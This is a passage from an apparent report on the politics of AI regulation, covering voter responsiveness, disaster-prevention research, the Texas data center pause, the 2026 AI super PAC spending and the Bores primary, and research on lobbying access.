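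All these studies measure broad left-right positions, which politicians may have held for decades. AI is a newer issue, and many officeholders have no long record on it to defend, so they might change position more easily. The research gives less reason to expect that such changes would quickly produce a lasting policy.

### Whose opinion counts

Politicians who respond to opinion may respond mainly to people with money. In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page examined 1,779 policy changes that pollsters had asked Americans about between 1981 and 2002. For each, they estimated support among people at the median income and at the 90th percentile. They also recorded which side major interest groups took and whether the government adopted the change within four years.

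The views of middle-income people predicted policy when Gilens and Page considered them alone. When the same statistical model also included the other groups, the estimated influence of middle-income people fell to 0.03, compared with 0.76 for the affluent and 0.56 for interest groups. The government also usually left policy unchanged. Even when about 80% of the public favored a change, the government adopted it only 43% of the time.

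Critics focused on the comparison between the rich and the middle class. In *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017), J. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien pointed out that majorities of the two groups disagreed on only 185 of the 1,779 proposals. In those cases the rich got their way 53% of the time and the middle class 47%, a much smaller gap than the main result suggests. Omar Bashir (2015) used simulations to show that when two groups' opinions are this similar, Gilens and Page's test can greatly underestimate the influence of middle-income people. Peter Enns (2015) argued that policy would often follow the middle class even if only the rich had influence, because proposals with more support among the rich tend to have more support among the middle class too.

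Enns's point is more reassuring about outcomes than about control. Gilens and Page themselves accepted that ordinary citizens often get what they want when the affluent want it too. But if people get the AI policy they prefer only because the affluent also prefer it, they would have no way to insist on it once the affluent changed their minds. The criticisms also do less to weaken the finding about interest groups, which matters here because AI companies are well organized.

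### Harm that has not happened yet

Voters who have experienced harm can punish politicians for it. Much of AI safety policy aims to prevent harm that has not yet occurred, such as a disease outbreak that someone causes with a frontier model's help, so voters will see no result if the policy works.

Natural disasters provide some evidence on whether voters reward prevention. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared federal disaster spending in US counties with votes for the president's party in the five elections from 1988 to 2004. It controlled for lasting differences between counties and for national conditions in each election year, in effect testing whether a county voted differently when it received more money than usual.

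Voters rewarded the president's party for disaster relief. Raising relief from $1 to $10 per person gained the party about 0.77 percentage points, and on average it gained one extra vote for about every $27,000 in relief. Preparedness spending, which included flood protection and emergency planning, had no detectable effect on votes, even though Healy and Malhotra estimated that $1 of it prevented more than $7 of damage in a single election cycle and about $15 in the long run. From 1985 to 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

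Impatience doesn't seem to explain this, despite the paper's title. Relief in the year before an election had about the same effect as relief over the previous three years. Voters also didn't reward preparedness projects that began and ended within one presidential term, even though the president's party could have claimed clear credit for them. They rewarded relief that went directly to individuals, while relief for collective purposes, such as clearing debris, had no detectable effect on votes.

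Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) argue in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* that political scientists have wrongly concluded from such results that voters don't want prevention. In their 2021 survey of 2,932 American adults, 69% would have put prevention ahead of relief and 20% would have done the opposite. Participants also rated hypothetical governors running for re-election, some of whom had raised taxes and cut other programs to pay for prevention or relief. Spending more on prevention won them 3.3 times as much support as spending more on relief.

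People may be more generous in a survey than in a voting booth, so Gilens and colleagues also looked at statewide ballot measures on disaster prevention. Legislatures had referred 11 of these to voters at general elections, and voters approved 82% of them, compared with 75% of all measures referred this way in a similar period. The difference means little with so few cases, but there is no sign that voters disliked paying for prevention.

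The two studies are consistent if voters value prevention but rarely notice it. The survey told participants what each governor had done, but in a real election many voters wouldn't know. Relief is easier to notice because it follows an event that is already in the news. Gilens and colleagues also cite research showing that state legislators wrongly think their constituents care more about relief than prevention. Legislators who believe this may not publicize preventive work, making voters even less likely to reward it. Governments do sometimes invest heavily in prevention, as they did in airport security after the attacks of September 11, 2001, but Healy and Malhotra note that airport security is unusually visible.

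Safety rules for frontier AI share the features that made preparedness politically unrewarding. Everyone benefits a little, nobody receives a check, and no legislator can point to the attack that a testing requirement prevented. Suppose that blocking a rule adds a 2% chance of a disaster before the next election, and that such a disaster would lower the legislator's chance of re-election by 50 points. The expected fall is one point, so with the earlier discount factor and value of office, the left side of the condition is 0.9. Even a modest gain from blocking the rule would then be enough to make blocking it worthwhile for the legislator. The size of the disaster hardly matters to this calculation, because voters can't take more from a politician than the office, and a disaster after the legislator retires doesn't count at all.

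AI is a harder case than floods in one respect. Floods recur, so Healy and Malhotra could use records of past damage to estimate what preparedness was worth. Nobody has comparable records for the worst harms AI might cause, and experts disagree about how likely those harms are. A politician who wants credit for preventing them must first convince voters that the danger was real.

AI may be easier in another respect. Disaster preparedness costs taxpayers money, while much of the direct cost of a safety rule would fall on a few companies, so voters may have less reason to object, although the companies have more. The disaster evidence also has little bearing on AI's visible effects, such as layoffs or a noisy data center, which voters can notice without an expert's help.

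Elections give politicians an incentive to choose measures that voters will notice over measures that work better. A temporary halt to construction, for example, is easy to announce and understand, whether or not it solves the problem. Maskin and Tirole, in *The Politician and the Judge*, treat such pandering as a drawback of making officials face re-election. Elections discipline officials but can also lead them to follow popular opinion too closely and neglect the welfare of minorities.

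### Greg Abbott's pause on data centers

Texas Governor Greg Abbott's reversal on data centers looks like a clear case of anticipation. In 2015 Abbott signed a law that gave large data centers 20-year tax breaks, and in November 2025 he was still promoting the industry at an event with Google. He changed his position in the summer of 2026, as rural communities fought projects that critics said would strain the power grid and water supplies (Mesa, 2026, *Greg Abbott lifts Texas data center pause after Gina Hinojosa win*). At a campaign stop on June 30, he called for ending the tax break and banning AI data centers in rural neighborhoods.

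In August, Texas Governor Greg Abbott paused new connections to the electric grid while its operator, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), audited the projects. *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals* (KERA News, 2026) explained that the pause could delay about 300 large data centers but didn't cover many other projects. On September 21, six weeks before the election, Abbott also told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits for data centers until ERCOT and the state water board had completed their audits (Cobler, *Texas pauses environmental permit approval for data centers*, 2026).

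Abbott said he acted to protect Texans, the grid and the water supply, but the timing fits an electoral explanation. The law firm Holland & Knight, in *Texas Governor Halts Data Center Environmental Permitting* (2026), noted that the affected rural residents were an important constituency in an election year. Abbott had won each of his earlier races for governor by double digits, but summer polls put him only 6 or 7 points ahead of his Democratic opponent, Gina Hinojosa. Even a modest increase in the risk of losing could have been enough to make him change course.

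The agency did not fully carry out the order. *Texas Continued Permitting Data Centers After Abbott's Pause, Report Finds* (Baddour, 2026) says that two advocacy groups, Public Citizen and FracTracker Alliance, identified 35 permitting actions in the weeks that followed. These included at least six new stormwater permits, which developers need before they can clear and excavate large sites (Foxhall, 2026, *Watchdog group criticizes TCEQ for advancing data center permits*). Some approvals had gone through an automated filing system. The agency eventually suspended 17 construction approvals, shut the system down and required paper applications. The continued permitting may have been an administrative failure rather than deliberate defiance, but ordinary voters could hardly have discovered it themselves.

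Hinojosa won with 52.8% of the vote, according to the Associated Press count in FOX 4's *Gina Hinojosa's victory in Texas governor's race a historic shift*. Trump said Abbott would have won if he hadn't become a "RINO" (Republican in name only) in his last six months, a period that included the data center reversal. Brendan Steinhauser, a former Republican campaign manager who now leads an AI safety group, told Nazzaro and Frazin that an earlier and stronger reversal might have helped, but that the margin made it hard to say Abbott would have won. Shortly before the result, the political scientist Calvin Jillson said in Radcliffe (2026), *Gina Hinojosa beats Greg Abbott, delivering Democrats' Texas dream*, that Abbott's main mistake was being a visible Republican in a bad year for the party. If Jillson is right, no position on data centers would have saved Abbott, and other governors can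 learn little from his defeat about whether to copy the pause.

After the November 3 election, Abbott no longer had to protect his chances of re-election. On November 13, his office told the environmental agency that ERCOT had finished gathering information on how data centers might affect nearby communities. By November 16 the agency was issuing permits again, so the halt lasted at most eight weeks. One of the first approvals was for a gas-fired power plant to serve a $24 billion SpaceX data center project.

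Abbott's order had tied the halt to ERCOT's review, and ERCOT had received responses from 433 of 465 projects. But its full findings were not due until December 10, and community impact was only one of the subjects Abbott had asked about, as La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* points out. Ending the halt quickly is what the condition predicts for a politician with no next election, but Abbott might have ended it just as quickly if he had won, so this is weaker evidence than it seems.

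Hinojosa had predicted months earlier that Abbott would lift the pause right after the election. Her campaign argued that only "real laws" would protect Texans. Laws are a practical answer to the problem of believable promises that Lee and colleagues describe, because a governor can cancel a directive with a letter, but repealing a statute takes a majority of the legislature.

Hinojosa now faces the same problem. She promised a moratorium on new permits until legislators pass protections, but since winning she has tried to reassure businesses that she doesn't hate data centers. When she takes office on January 19, 2027, she can replace Abbott's directives and choose who chairs the environmental agency and the utility commission. For permanent rules she needs the legislature, which convenes on January 12 and still has a Republican majority. Repealing the tax break has support in both parties,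 and the 23 senators behind the repeal bill include the finance committee's Republican chair. But Mesa notes that bills passed in the spring generally wouldn't take effect until September 1, 2027, about ten months after the election.

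## Campaign money from the AI industry and its critics

Officeholders who worry about re-election have to think about well-funded groups as well as voters. In 2026 two networks of super PACs spent heavily on congressional elections, one favoring light rules for AI companies and the other favoring stricter ones. People who work for or invest in AI companies provide much of the money for both networks.

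### How a single-issue super PAC works

The pro-industry network, Leading the Future, took its approach from Fairshake, a super PAC that cryptocurrency companies and investors funded to get friendlier laws. Fairshake spent nearly $200 million on the 2024 elections, according to newmoney's *Γιατί το super PAC της AI δεν καταφέρνει να επηρεάσει την πολιτική*.

Such a group begins by raising a large fund and making sure politicians know about it. A legislator who expects millions of dollars in attack ads may drop a bill before the group spends anything, so the announced total can matter as much as the money in the bank. NOTUS (2026) reported that Leading the Future and its affiliates said they had raised $125 million in the second half of 2025. Leading the Future's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026), filed by the main committee, lists $50.3 million for that period. Some of the difference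 may be money held by the affiliates, and some may be pledges.

The group then looks for primaries in safe districts, where the primary effectively decides who goes to Congress, few people vote, and party labels don't help them choose. Advertising is also cheap compared with what is at stake. A Leading the Future affiliate spent about $372,000 on an ad for Chris Gober, who won the Republican nomination for an open House seat in Texas, according to The Texas Tribune (2026).

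The ads are usually about subjects other than AI. Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026) describes Leading the Future's plan to talk about subjects such as immigration and the economy, even if that means never mentioning AI. The pro-regulation network does this too. Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026) reports that one ad for Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican the network supported, quoted Trump's praise of her. Voters learn nothing about a candidate's AI policy from an ad like this, so money spent to influence AI policy can help decide an election in which hardly anyone is voting on AI.

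Next, the group tries to defeat a prominent opponent as a warning to others. In 2024 Fairshake spent about $10 million against Katie Porter, a California Democrat who lost a Senate primary, and about $40 million to unseat Sherrod Brown of Ohio, who chaired the Senate banking committee. Much of the remaining money goes to candidates who will probably win anyway. This spending changes few results, but it earns goodwill and lets the group advertise a high success rate.

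A warning like this mainly affects politicians who take the lead on an issue, such as a bill's sponsor, because a group with limited money may be able to attack only a few of the bill's supporters. In the earlier example, where office was worth 100, a 5-point fall in the chance of re-election meant a loss of 4.5 for a politician. A sponsor who is certain to be attacked faces that whole loss. If the group can afford to attack only 4 of the bill's 100 supporters and picks them at random, each supporter's expected loss is only 0.18.

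Congress passed its first major crypto law in July 2025. Fairshake may have helped, but it is hard to say how much, because Trump had also campaigned on friendlier crypto policy. The group did worse in 2026. NDTV Profit reports that it spent $166 million, and Miller and colleagues count it among the election's big losers. Brown won back a Senate seat after two years out of office.

### Who pays for the AI groups

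Leading the Future's main committee received nearly all its money in 2025 from one investment firm and one couple. Its filing lists $25 million from Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that also helped fund Fairshake, and $12.5 million each from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna. Perplexity, an AI search company, gave the remaining $100,000 in contributions. Andreessen Horowitz's founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, gave another $25 million in February 2026, according to Citation Needed, which tracks election filings.

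Leading the Future passes money to Think Big, which supports Democrats, and American Mission, which supports Republicans. A related nonprofit, Build American AI, runs issue campaigns and doesn't have to name its donors. The network's leaders are Zac Moffatt, a Republican operative, and Josh Vlasto, a former Democratic aide who was once Fairshake's spokesperson (HR NEWS (2026), in *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms*).

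The pro-regulation network has a similar structure. Former congressmen Brad Carson, a Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Republican, run Public First. Its nonprofit, Public First Action, is linked to three super PACs: Public First; Jobs and Democracy, which supports Democrats; and Defending Our Values, which supports Republicans. Public First Action had raised more than $80 million by the end of June 2026, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026).

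Outsiders can't tell exactly where that $80 million came from. Scripps News reported that half of it came from Anthropic, but other reports put the company's gift at $20 million, a quarter of the total. NDTV Profit also names Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as a funder.

Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* revealed that Anthropic had barred Public First from using its $20 million donation in federal elections. For the previous two months, most observers had assumed the money would pay for election ads. Transformer notes that this assumption probably made Public First look like a stronger rival to Leading the Future. The donation may also have helped indirectly. Nonprofits of this kind are usually understood to be required to keep election spending below half of their total, so spending more on public education lets them spend more of other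 donors' money on elections.

Disclosure rules leave voters with incomplete information about both networks. By early July, Public First's three super PACs had reported raising $9.2 million but spending $20.8 million, according to Citation Needed. They had to report large ad purchases within a day or two but donations only at longer intervals, so a voter could see an ad and vote before learning who had paid for it. The Campaign Legal Center, a watchdog group, filed a complaint about Think Big and American Mission, from the other network, alleging that each had sent more than 90% of its spending to two Delaware corporations, which hid the firms that made the ads (Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026)).

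Meta, the owner of Facebook, concentrated on state elections. It announced $20 million for a California super PAC and $45 million for another called the American Technology Excellence Project. An online tracker, *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* (2026), had found only $1.9 million in Meta spending by June 22.

Guardrails Alliance, a much smaller group that Shaunna Thomas founded in June 2026, opposes candidates whom the AI industry supports. Seven OpenAI employees gave it more than $215,000, partly to counter the network that their company's president was funding (Fearn, 2026, *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President*). Its largest efforts were against Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat, and Aaron Flint, a Montana Republican. Both lost (Daily Caller News Foundation, *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*).

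| Group | Known donors | Main aim | Reported spending in 2026 elections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Andreessen Horowitz, the Brockmans | One light federal rulebook instead of state laws | at least $54 million |
| Public First | Anthropic (not for federal elections), Dario Amodei | Stricter safety rules | over $63 million |
| Meta's committees | Meta | Influence in state elections | $1.9 million by June 22 |
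| Guardrails Alliance | OpenAI employees, among others | Defeating industry-backed candidates | over $2.3 million on three candidates |

The two networks' totals add up to $117 million, well above the $72.3 million that Gage counted for AI-focused super PACs. Public First reported its own figure, and the networks' totals probably include spending by nonprofits or in state races. Elon Musk alone put far more into the 2026 elections, at least $445 million. About half of his money went to Republicans in Texas, who lost nearly all the statewide races.

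### What the two networks want

Leading the Future argues that companies can't work efficiently under dozens of different state laws. Its spokesman, Jesse Hunt, says it wants a national framework that creates American jobs, protects consumers and keeps the country ahead of China. OpenAI also favors regulation only at the federal level, though it says no outside political group represents it.

Public First says that companies need firmer safety rules and that someone has to support politicians who will pass them. Anthropic gave a similar reason for its donation, saying that vast resources had gone to opponents of regulation while few organized efforts helped people who understood the risks (Birnbaum, in *Anthropic pledges $20 million to candidates who favor AI safety*). Some of Public First's early ads mentioned technology policy. One campaign praised Senator Marsha Blackburn's work on children's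 online safety, and another praised Senator Pete Ricketts's support for limits on chip exports to China.

Both arguments fit their funders' business interests. Andreessen Horowitz owns a large stake in OpenAI and has invested in many AI startups, which could find it expensive to follow fifty sets of state rules. Anthropic competes with OpenAI, and Citation Needed notes that critics suspect it of promoting rules that would benefit its own business. A policy can benefit both a company and the public, so these interests don't settle who is right. NDTV Profit describes both alliances as unabashed promoters of AI, and neither campaigns for a general halt to AI development. Industry money therefore supports only some of the views voters hold, even when it funds both sides of an election.

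### The Alex Bores primary

Alex Bores, a Democratic state legislator, sponsored New York's RAISE Act, a safety law for developers of frontier AI. On October 20, 2025, he announced a run for an open US House seat in Manhattan. The district is so Democratic that the party's primary winner was almost certain to win the seat. In November, Leading the Future declared Bores its main target.

Think Big spent over $8 million opposing Bores, and Public First spent $15 million supporting him. About 90,000 people had voted in the district's recent primaries, so with the same turnout, the groups would have spent about $89 and $167 per voter. On June 23, 2026, Bores lost to another state legislator, Micah Lasher, by roughly four percentage points, according to City & State's *Micah takes Manhattan* (2026).

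There are good reasons to doubt that Leading the Future's ads caused Bores to lose, though they may have. Lasher had been the favorite from the start, with support from the retiring congressman, Jerry Nadler, and former mayor Michael Bloomberg. He had also worked for the governor, Kathy Hochul. Nearly twice as much AI money supported Bores as opposed him. The attacks also helped Bores get national news coverage, which first-time House candidates don't usually get much of, because many news organizations reported on the billionaires who were trying to stop him. Bores also began to talk about AI much more.

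The ads could deter other legislators from backing AI laws even if they had no effect on the result. Those legislators saw Bores, the sponsor of a state AI law, lose after facing $8 million in hostile ads, and few of them will have studied how many votes the ads changed. Eric Neyman, a writer on political donations who supported Bores, argued before the vote that deterrence was the network's real purpose and that it could take credit for a defeat that was likely anyway. Neyman's contacts in Washington said the strategy was working.

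The attack also energized Leading the Future's opponents. Public First Action said it raised $20 million in the ten days up to June 30, which included the primary, and its organizers attributed the surge to a backlash against pro-AI spending. The sponsors of two other major state AI laws, Manny Rutinel of Colorado and Scott Wiener of California, won House seats in November with Public First's help.

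Leading the Future also lost two important donors. It had said the Brockmans would give a second $25 million in early 2026, but the money never came. In June, Greg Brockman told OpenAI staff that the couple had no plans to donate more and felt "terrible" that the super PAC had become such a distraction (Stan, 2026, *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*). Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic donor, distanced himself from it in October and said he would not give again.

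NDTV Profit links Brockman's withdrawal to employees' anger after the Bores race, but the timing doesn't quite fit. The donation was already months late when Bores lost, and Brockman's message to staff seems to have come before the primary. Pressure from employees may still have been decisive, since many had long criticized the super PAC as an attempt by OpenAI's leaders to block regulation. The withdrawal didn't leave the super PAC, Leading the Future, short of money. It had $31.5 million at the end of June, after transferring $20 million to its affiliates (Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026)).

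### Why both networks avoided close races in November

After the primaries, both networks largely stopped spending on competitive races. HR NEWS, citing The Intercept's analysis of election filings, reports that they spent $50.7 million on primaries but had put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general elections by late October.

Leading the Future says it prefers primaries because money does more there to make candidates known and to influence their approach to AI (UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*). Its critics think it turned to primaries because AI had become so unpopular that candidates no longer wanted the group's help. Both explanations may be partly right. Primaries had been part of the group's plan from the start, but Fairshake, the model for that plan, spent heavily in the 2024 general election to defeat Brown.

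The main exception was Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina. When she was unexpectedly at risk of losing, American Mission and a new allied committee, Building the Future, spent $4.8 million to defend her seat. She lost with 46.5% of the vote in a state that Trump had carried by 18 points. Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina and Aaron Flint in Montana each received more than $500,000 from American Mission and also lost.

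### Why win rates mislead

When NDTV Profit published its count, 41 of the 48 congressional candidates that Leading the Future supported had won (85%), with two races undecided. Public First's candidates had won 10 of 17 races (59%). These rates are weak evidence of which network had more influence, because Leading the Future supported many candidates in safe seats.

A fair test of whether a group's money affects elections would compare the results with each candidate's chances before the group stepped in. Suppose, using invented odds, that one group supports 40 candidates who each have a 98% chance of winning and 8 who each have a 50% chance, while another supports 17 who each have a 50% chance. Even if the money has no effect, the first group can expect 0.98 × 40 + 0.5 × 8 = 43.2 wins and the second can expect 8.5. If the first group then won 41 of its 48 races, that would be slightly fewer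 than expected, while 10 wins out of 17 for the second would be slightly more.

In primaries, too, it can be hard to separate the effect of money from a candidate's popularity. By May, Leading the Future was claiming victories in North Carolina, Texas, Illinois and Georgia, but the network often chose front-runners. That month it supported Julia Letlow in Louisiana and Kevin Hern in Oklahoma, both favored to win and both endorsed by Trump (Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC*). Al Olszewski, a Republican in Montana, blamed his primary loss on $877,000 in ads funded by the AI industry, but he lost by 30 points, so the winner would probably have been ahead without them.

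Public First's lower win rate doesn't show that supporting AI rules hurt its candidates, because several of those who lost were Republicans in a year when their party did badly nearly everywhere.

### Winners who don't follow their funders

Donors also need the winner to act in their interest. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on ads for Byron Donalds, the Republican who won the governorship of Florida. Donalds then supported state AI rules that the network's funders oppose. The funders had no way to prevent this through their donations, since a super PAC can't take back its spending after the election.

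Ben McAdams, a Democrat who won a House seat in Utah, was among the network's biggest beneficiaries, but he called for "federal guardrails" and warned that AI could "destroy our kids". Leading the Future says it also wants a federal framework, so he may still vote as it hopes. They could disagree, though, about how strict the framework should be and whether it should override state laws.

Jimmy Panetta, a California Democrat, received nearly $600,000 in support and takes a position close to the network's. That doesn't show that money changed his mind, because the network looks for candidates who already agree with it. Public First likewise supported Rutinel and Wiener because of laws they had already sponsored. This is selection by donors, as described in the previous section. It can change policy without a bargain between donors and candidates if the money decides who wins.

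Industry donors may gain more from allies in Congress who block bills than from those who pass them. Hunt pointed out after the election that AI regulation needs 60 votes to pass the Senate. Leading the Future's main goal, a federal law that overrides state rules, also needs 60 votes, so its allies can block new federal rules far more easily than they can remove the state laws its funders dislike.

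### What research finds that money buys

Political scientists have found less evidence that contributions buy policy than many voters would expect. *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?*, by Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder (2003), argues that if contributions bought government favors, they would be so profitable that companies would give far more than they do. The paper reviews nearly 40 studies of whether contributions change legislators' votes. In about three out of four instances, contributions had no statistically significant effect or had the opposite of the expected effect. The paper concludes that most people who give to campaigns do so as a way of taking part in politics, much as they might join a club or support a charity.

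Comparing votes with donations can't easily show whether money influences politicians, because donors give to politicians who already agree with them. Anthony Fowler, Haritz Garro and Jörg Spenkuch (2020) avoided this problem in *Quid Pro Quo?* by studying very close elections, in which luck largely decides who wins. If politicians return favors, a company's share price should rise more when a candidate it supported barely wins than when one barely loses. They also looked at how share prices moved as the odds in Senate races changed. They found no financial benefit to the companies with either method, and their estimates were precise enough to rule out even modest average gains.

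These studies mostly concern ordinary contributions, which the law limits to a few thousand dollars from a company's political committee, while a super PAC can spend $8 million against one person. Voting records also don't show the bills that legislators were too frightened to introduce, and preventing such bills is the main purpose of a warning. And an average result across many companies could hide a large benefit to one industry with a single overriding goal. The research is good evidence against the idea that politicians routinely sell their votes to donors, but it is less informative about threats.

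Advertising seems to change few votes in general elections. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Joshua Kalla and David Broockman, 2018) combined 49 field experiments in which campaigns contacted randomly selected voters, for instance by mail or at the door. Its best estimate of the effect on whom people voted for was zero. By election day most voters know which party they prefer, and another leaflet doesn't change that. When campaigns contacted people many months earlier, some changed their minds, but the effect had faded by election day.

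Kalla and Broockman did find effects in primaries and ballot measures, where voters have no party label to rely on. This supports Leading the Future's preference for primaries. There is less evidence on television advertising, which both AI networks use heavily, because few of the experiments tested it.

Campaign spending can fail in primaries too. In 2022 a super PAC funded mainly by the crypto entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried spent more than $10 million to support Carrick Flynn, a first-time candidate for an open House seat in Oregon. Flynn lost the Democratic primary by a wide margin.

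### An estimate of what a donation to Bores was worth

Eric Neyman estimated how much a donation to Bores would raise his chance of winning. He published the estimate the day Bores entered the race, and Michael Dickens, who also writes about charitable giving, later checked it. A donation can change the result only if Bores would otherwise lose very narrowly, so Neyman multiplied the chance of such a loss by the number of votes the donation could add.

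| Input | Neyman, October 2025 | Dickens's check |
|---|---|---|
| Votes in the primary | 90,000 | Reasonable, though turnout was 45,000 in 2018 and 17,000 in 2016 |
| Winner's margin | Equally likely to be anything from 0 to 30 points | Reasonable |
| Chance that Bores is in the top two | 2/3 | No objection |
| Chance that Bores is the loser of a close race | 1/2 | No objection |
| Cost of one extra vote | $300 | Plausible, but very uncertain |
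| Bonus for early money | 2 times (2.5 on the first day) | Probably between 1.33 and 3 times |
| Loss from opponents' reaction | 10% | Seems too low, but no better figure |

The chance of a margin below one point is 1 in 30. Multiplying that by 2/3 and 1/2 gives a 1 in 90 chance, or 1.1%, that Bores loses by less than a point. Neyman's more detailed simulation gave 1.45%. Because 1,000 votes would be about 1.1% of the total, he put the chance of Bores losing by fewer than 1,000 votes at 1.6%.

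Gaining 1,000 votes at $300 each would cost $300,000 and raise the chance of winning by 1.6 percentage points, which is about $190,000 per point. Early donations are worth more because they help a candidate look strong and win endorsements, so Neyman divided this figure by 2.5 and got roughly $75,000. He then allowed for the possibility that more money for Bores would provoke more industry spending. His final estimates were $85,000 per percentage point on the first day and $105,000 for the rest of 2025.

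The cost of a vote is the least reliable number. Neyman started from a rule of thumb of $100 per vote in a typical primary and tripled it because New York is expensive and the race would get unusual attention. Dickens spent 15 minutes looking for studies and found the guess reasonable, but thought the true figure could easily be several times higher or lower.

Dickens replaced most of the model's single numbers with ranges and ran it again. For donations made later in 2025, he found an even chance that one percentage point cost between $36,000 and $380,000. Neyman's stated uncertainty implies a narrower range of about $49,000 to $210,000. The check supported the structure of the estimate but showed that Neyman had been too sure of the result.

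By April 2026 Neyman had raised his estimate of Bores's chance of winning from 20% to 30%. But so much money had gone into the race that he now expected a $3,500 donation to bring in about 5 votes instead of 12, or $700 per vote. The donation would raise Bores's chance of winning by a little over 0.01 percentage points, so each point would cost up to $350,000, about four times the first-day figure.

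The outcome can't confirm or refute a 30% chance of winning, because candidates with that chance usually lose. With 90,000 votes cast, the four-point margin was about 3,600 votes, so no ordinary donor could have closed the gap. Neyman had expected the industry's super PAC to spend around $2 million if it joined the race, a quarter of what it spent.

The price of $700 per vote also looks too low for spending on this scale. Public First outspent Think Big by about $7 million. At that price, the difference should have gained Bores 10,000 votes, which would mean he would have lost by about 15 points without either group's spending. More likely, each extra million bought fewer votes than the last. Neyman thought super PAC money was perhaps a quarter as effective as early donations to the candidate, partly because super PACs can't coordinate with the campaign.

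Neyman also estimated that a Bores victory would lower the risk of an existential catastrophe by about 1 in 5,000. He got this figure by multiplying several guesses about Bores's future influence on legislation and AI policy, and he stressed that it depended on his own views about AI. At $85,000 for each percentage point added to Bores's chance of winning, 100 points would cost $8.5 million, so each 1-in-10,000 reduction in risk would cost about $4.25 million. Neyman didn't mean that $8.5 million would guarantee the seat.

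Dickens did not attempt this half of the estimate, saying that an election's effect on AI risk was much harder to work out than the cost of winning one. Past primaries give some idea of what a vote costs, but nobody has similar records of how much one new House member, among 435, can change AI policy.

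## Lobbying between elections

Lobbying means paid or organized efforts to influence officeholders and their staff directly. Voters elect Congress every two years, but lobbying continues between elections. It doesn't depend on persuading voters, so a company whose candidates lost can still influence the people who won.

### Why lobbyists help their friends

Lobbyists spend much of their time with legislators who already agree with them. The common views of lobbying, as a trade of donations for votes or an attempt to change legislators' minds, don't explain this. *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (Hall and Deardorff, 2006) offers an explanation based on the fact that legislators care about many issues but have little time and few staff. On this account, a lobbyist gives an ally research, news about what other offices are planning, and labor. This help doesn't change the legislator's opinions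 but makes them easier to act on.

Suppose a legislator's office can spend 40 hours a month on AI policy, and one amendment takes 40 hours to prepare. If a lobbyist supplies a draft, the supporting research and a count of likely votes, the office might need only 10 hours per amendment and could prepare four instead of one. This help would not show up in studies of whether donations change votes, because no legislator's vote has changed.

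The theory also explains why campaign donations look too small to be bribes. Hall and Deardorff discuss research on the 1985 farm bill in which a vote appeared to cost $180. The same theory explains why legislators make time for think tanks and charities that offer useful research but no campaign money.

Elections matter a great deal in this theory, since lobbyists can't help an ally who has lost office. But if an election leaves two camps in Congress equally large, the one with more lobbyists behind it will get more done. Hall and Miler (2021) extend the idea to federal agencies. Challenging an agency's decision takes a lot of work for little reward, so legislators do it more readily when lobbyists share the work. A chipmaker that dislikes an export rule could write hearing questions for a friendly senator.

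### Quiet issues and existing policy

The political scientist Pepper Culpepper studied how France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan made rules about who controls companies, a subject few voters follow. Organized managers largely wrote the rules. Culpepper attributed their influence to their lobbying capacity and legislators' deference, rather than to campaign donations. The main finding is that business loses power as voters pay more attention to an issue (Culpepper 2012, *Business Power and Democratic Politics*).

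Business benefits in two ways when voters pay little attention to an issue. A legislator who gives a company what it wants risks few votes. Governments also tend to hand technical questions to expert committees, and many of the experts work for the companies concerned.

Frank Baumgartner and colleagues studied a much wider range of subjects in *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009). They asked randomly chosen Washington lobbyists what they were working on, then followed the resulting 98 issues for up to four years. About 60% of the campaigns failed to change policy. The side with more money didn't reliably win, partly because wealthy groups often lined up on both sides. Defending existing policy was a much bigger advantage than having more money. Existing policy already reflects what powerful groups won in the past, so these findings are less reassuring than they sound.

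Congress has so far imposed no broad duties on AI companies, but the companies have also failed to persuade it to override state laws, as Fakti.bg's *AI firms spend record amounts on lobbying in US* (2026) notes.

### Do donors get meetings more easily?

Lobbyists need access to officials before they can help or persuade them. Kalla and Broockman (2016), in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, tested whether donors get more access. In the summer of 2013, the liberal group CREDO Action asked 191 U.S. representatives to each meet with about a dozen CREDO members from their district, seeking support for a bill to ban a chemical. The representatives all belonged to the same party, and none had yet cosponsored the bill.

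Everyone due to attend had donated to political campaigns, but only some offices learned this. The researchers sorted the offices into groups of three similar ones and picked one from each group at random. The email to that office described the visitors as "local campaign donors", while the other two offices received an otherwise identical email that said "local constituents". Staff at CREDO Action answered any questions from a prepared script so that they couldn't treat the two sets of offices differently.

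| Most senior person the group met | Described as constituents (127 offices) | Described as donors (64 offices) |
|---|---|---|
| Member of Congress | 2.4% | 7.8% |
| Member or chief of staff | 2.4% | 12.5% |
| Any senior official, including legislative directors | 5.5% | 18.8% |
| Anyone at all | 43.3% | 48.4% |

Donors were not much more likely to get a meeting, but they met more important people. The differences for the two groups that include senior staff are very unlikely to be due to chance, though the difference for members of Congress alone could be (p = 0.07).

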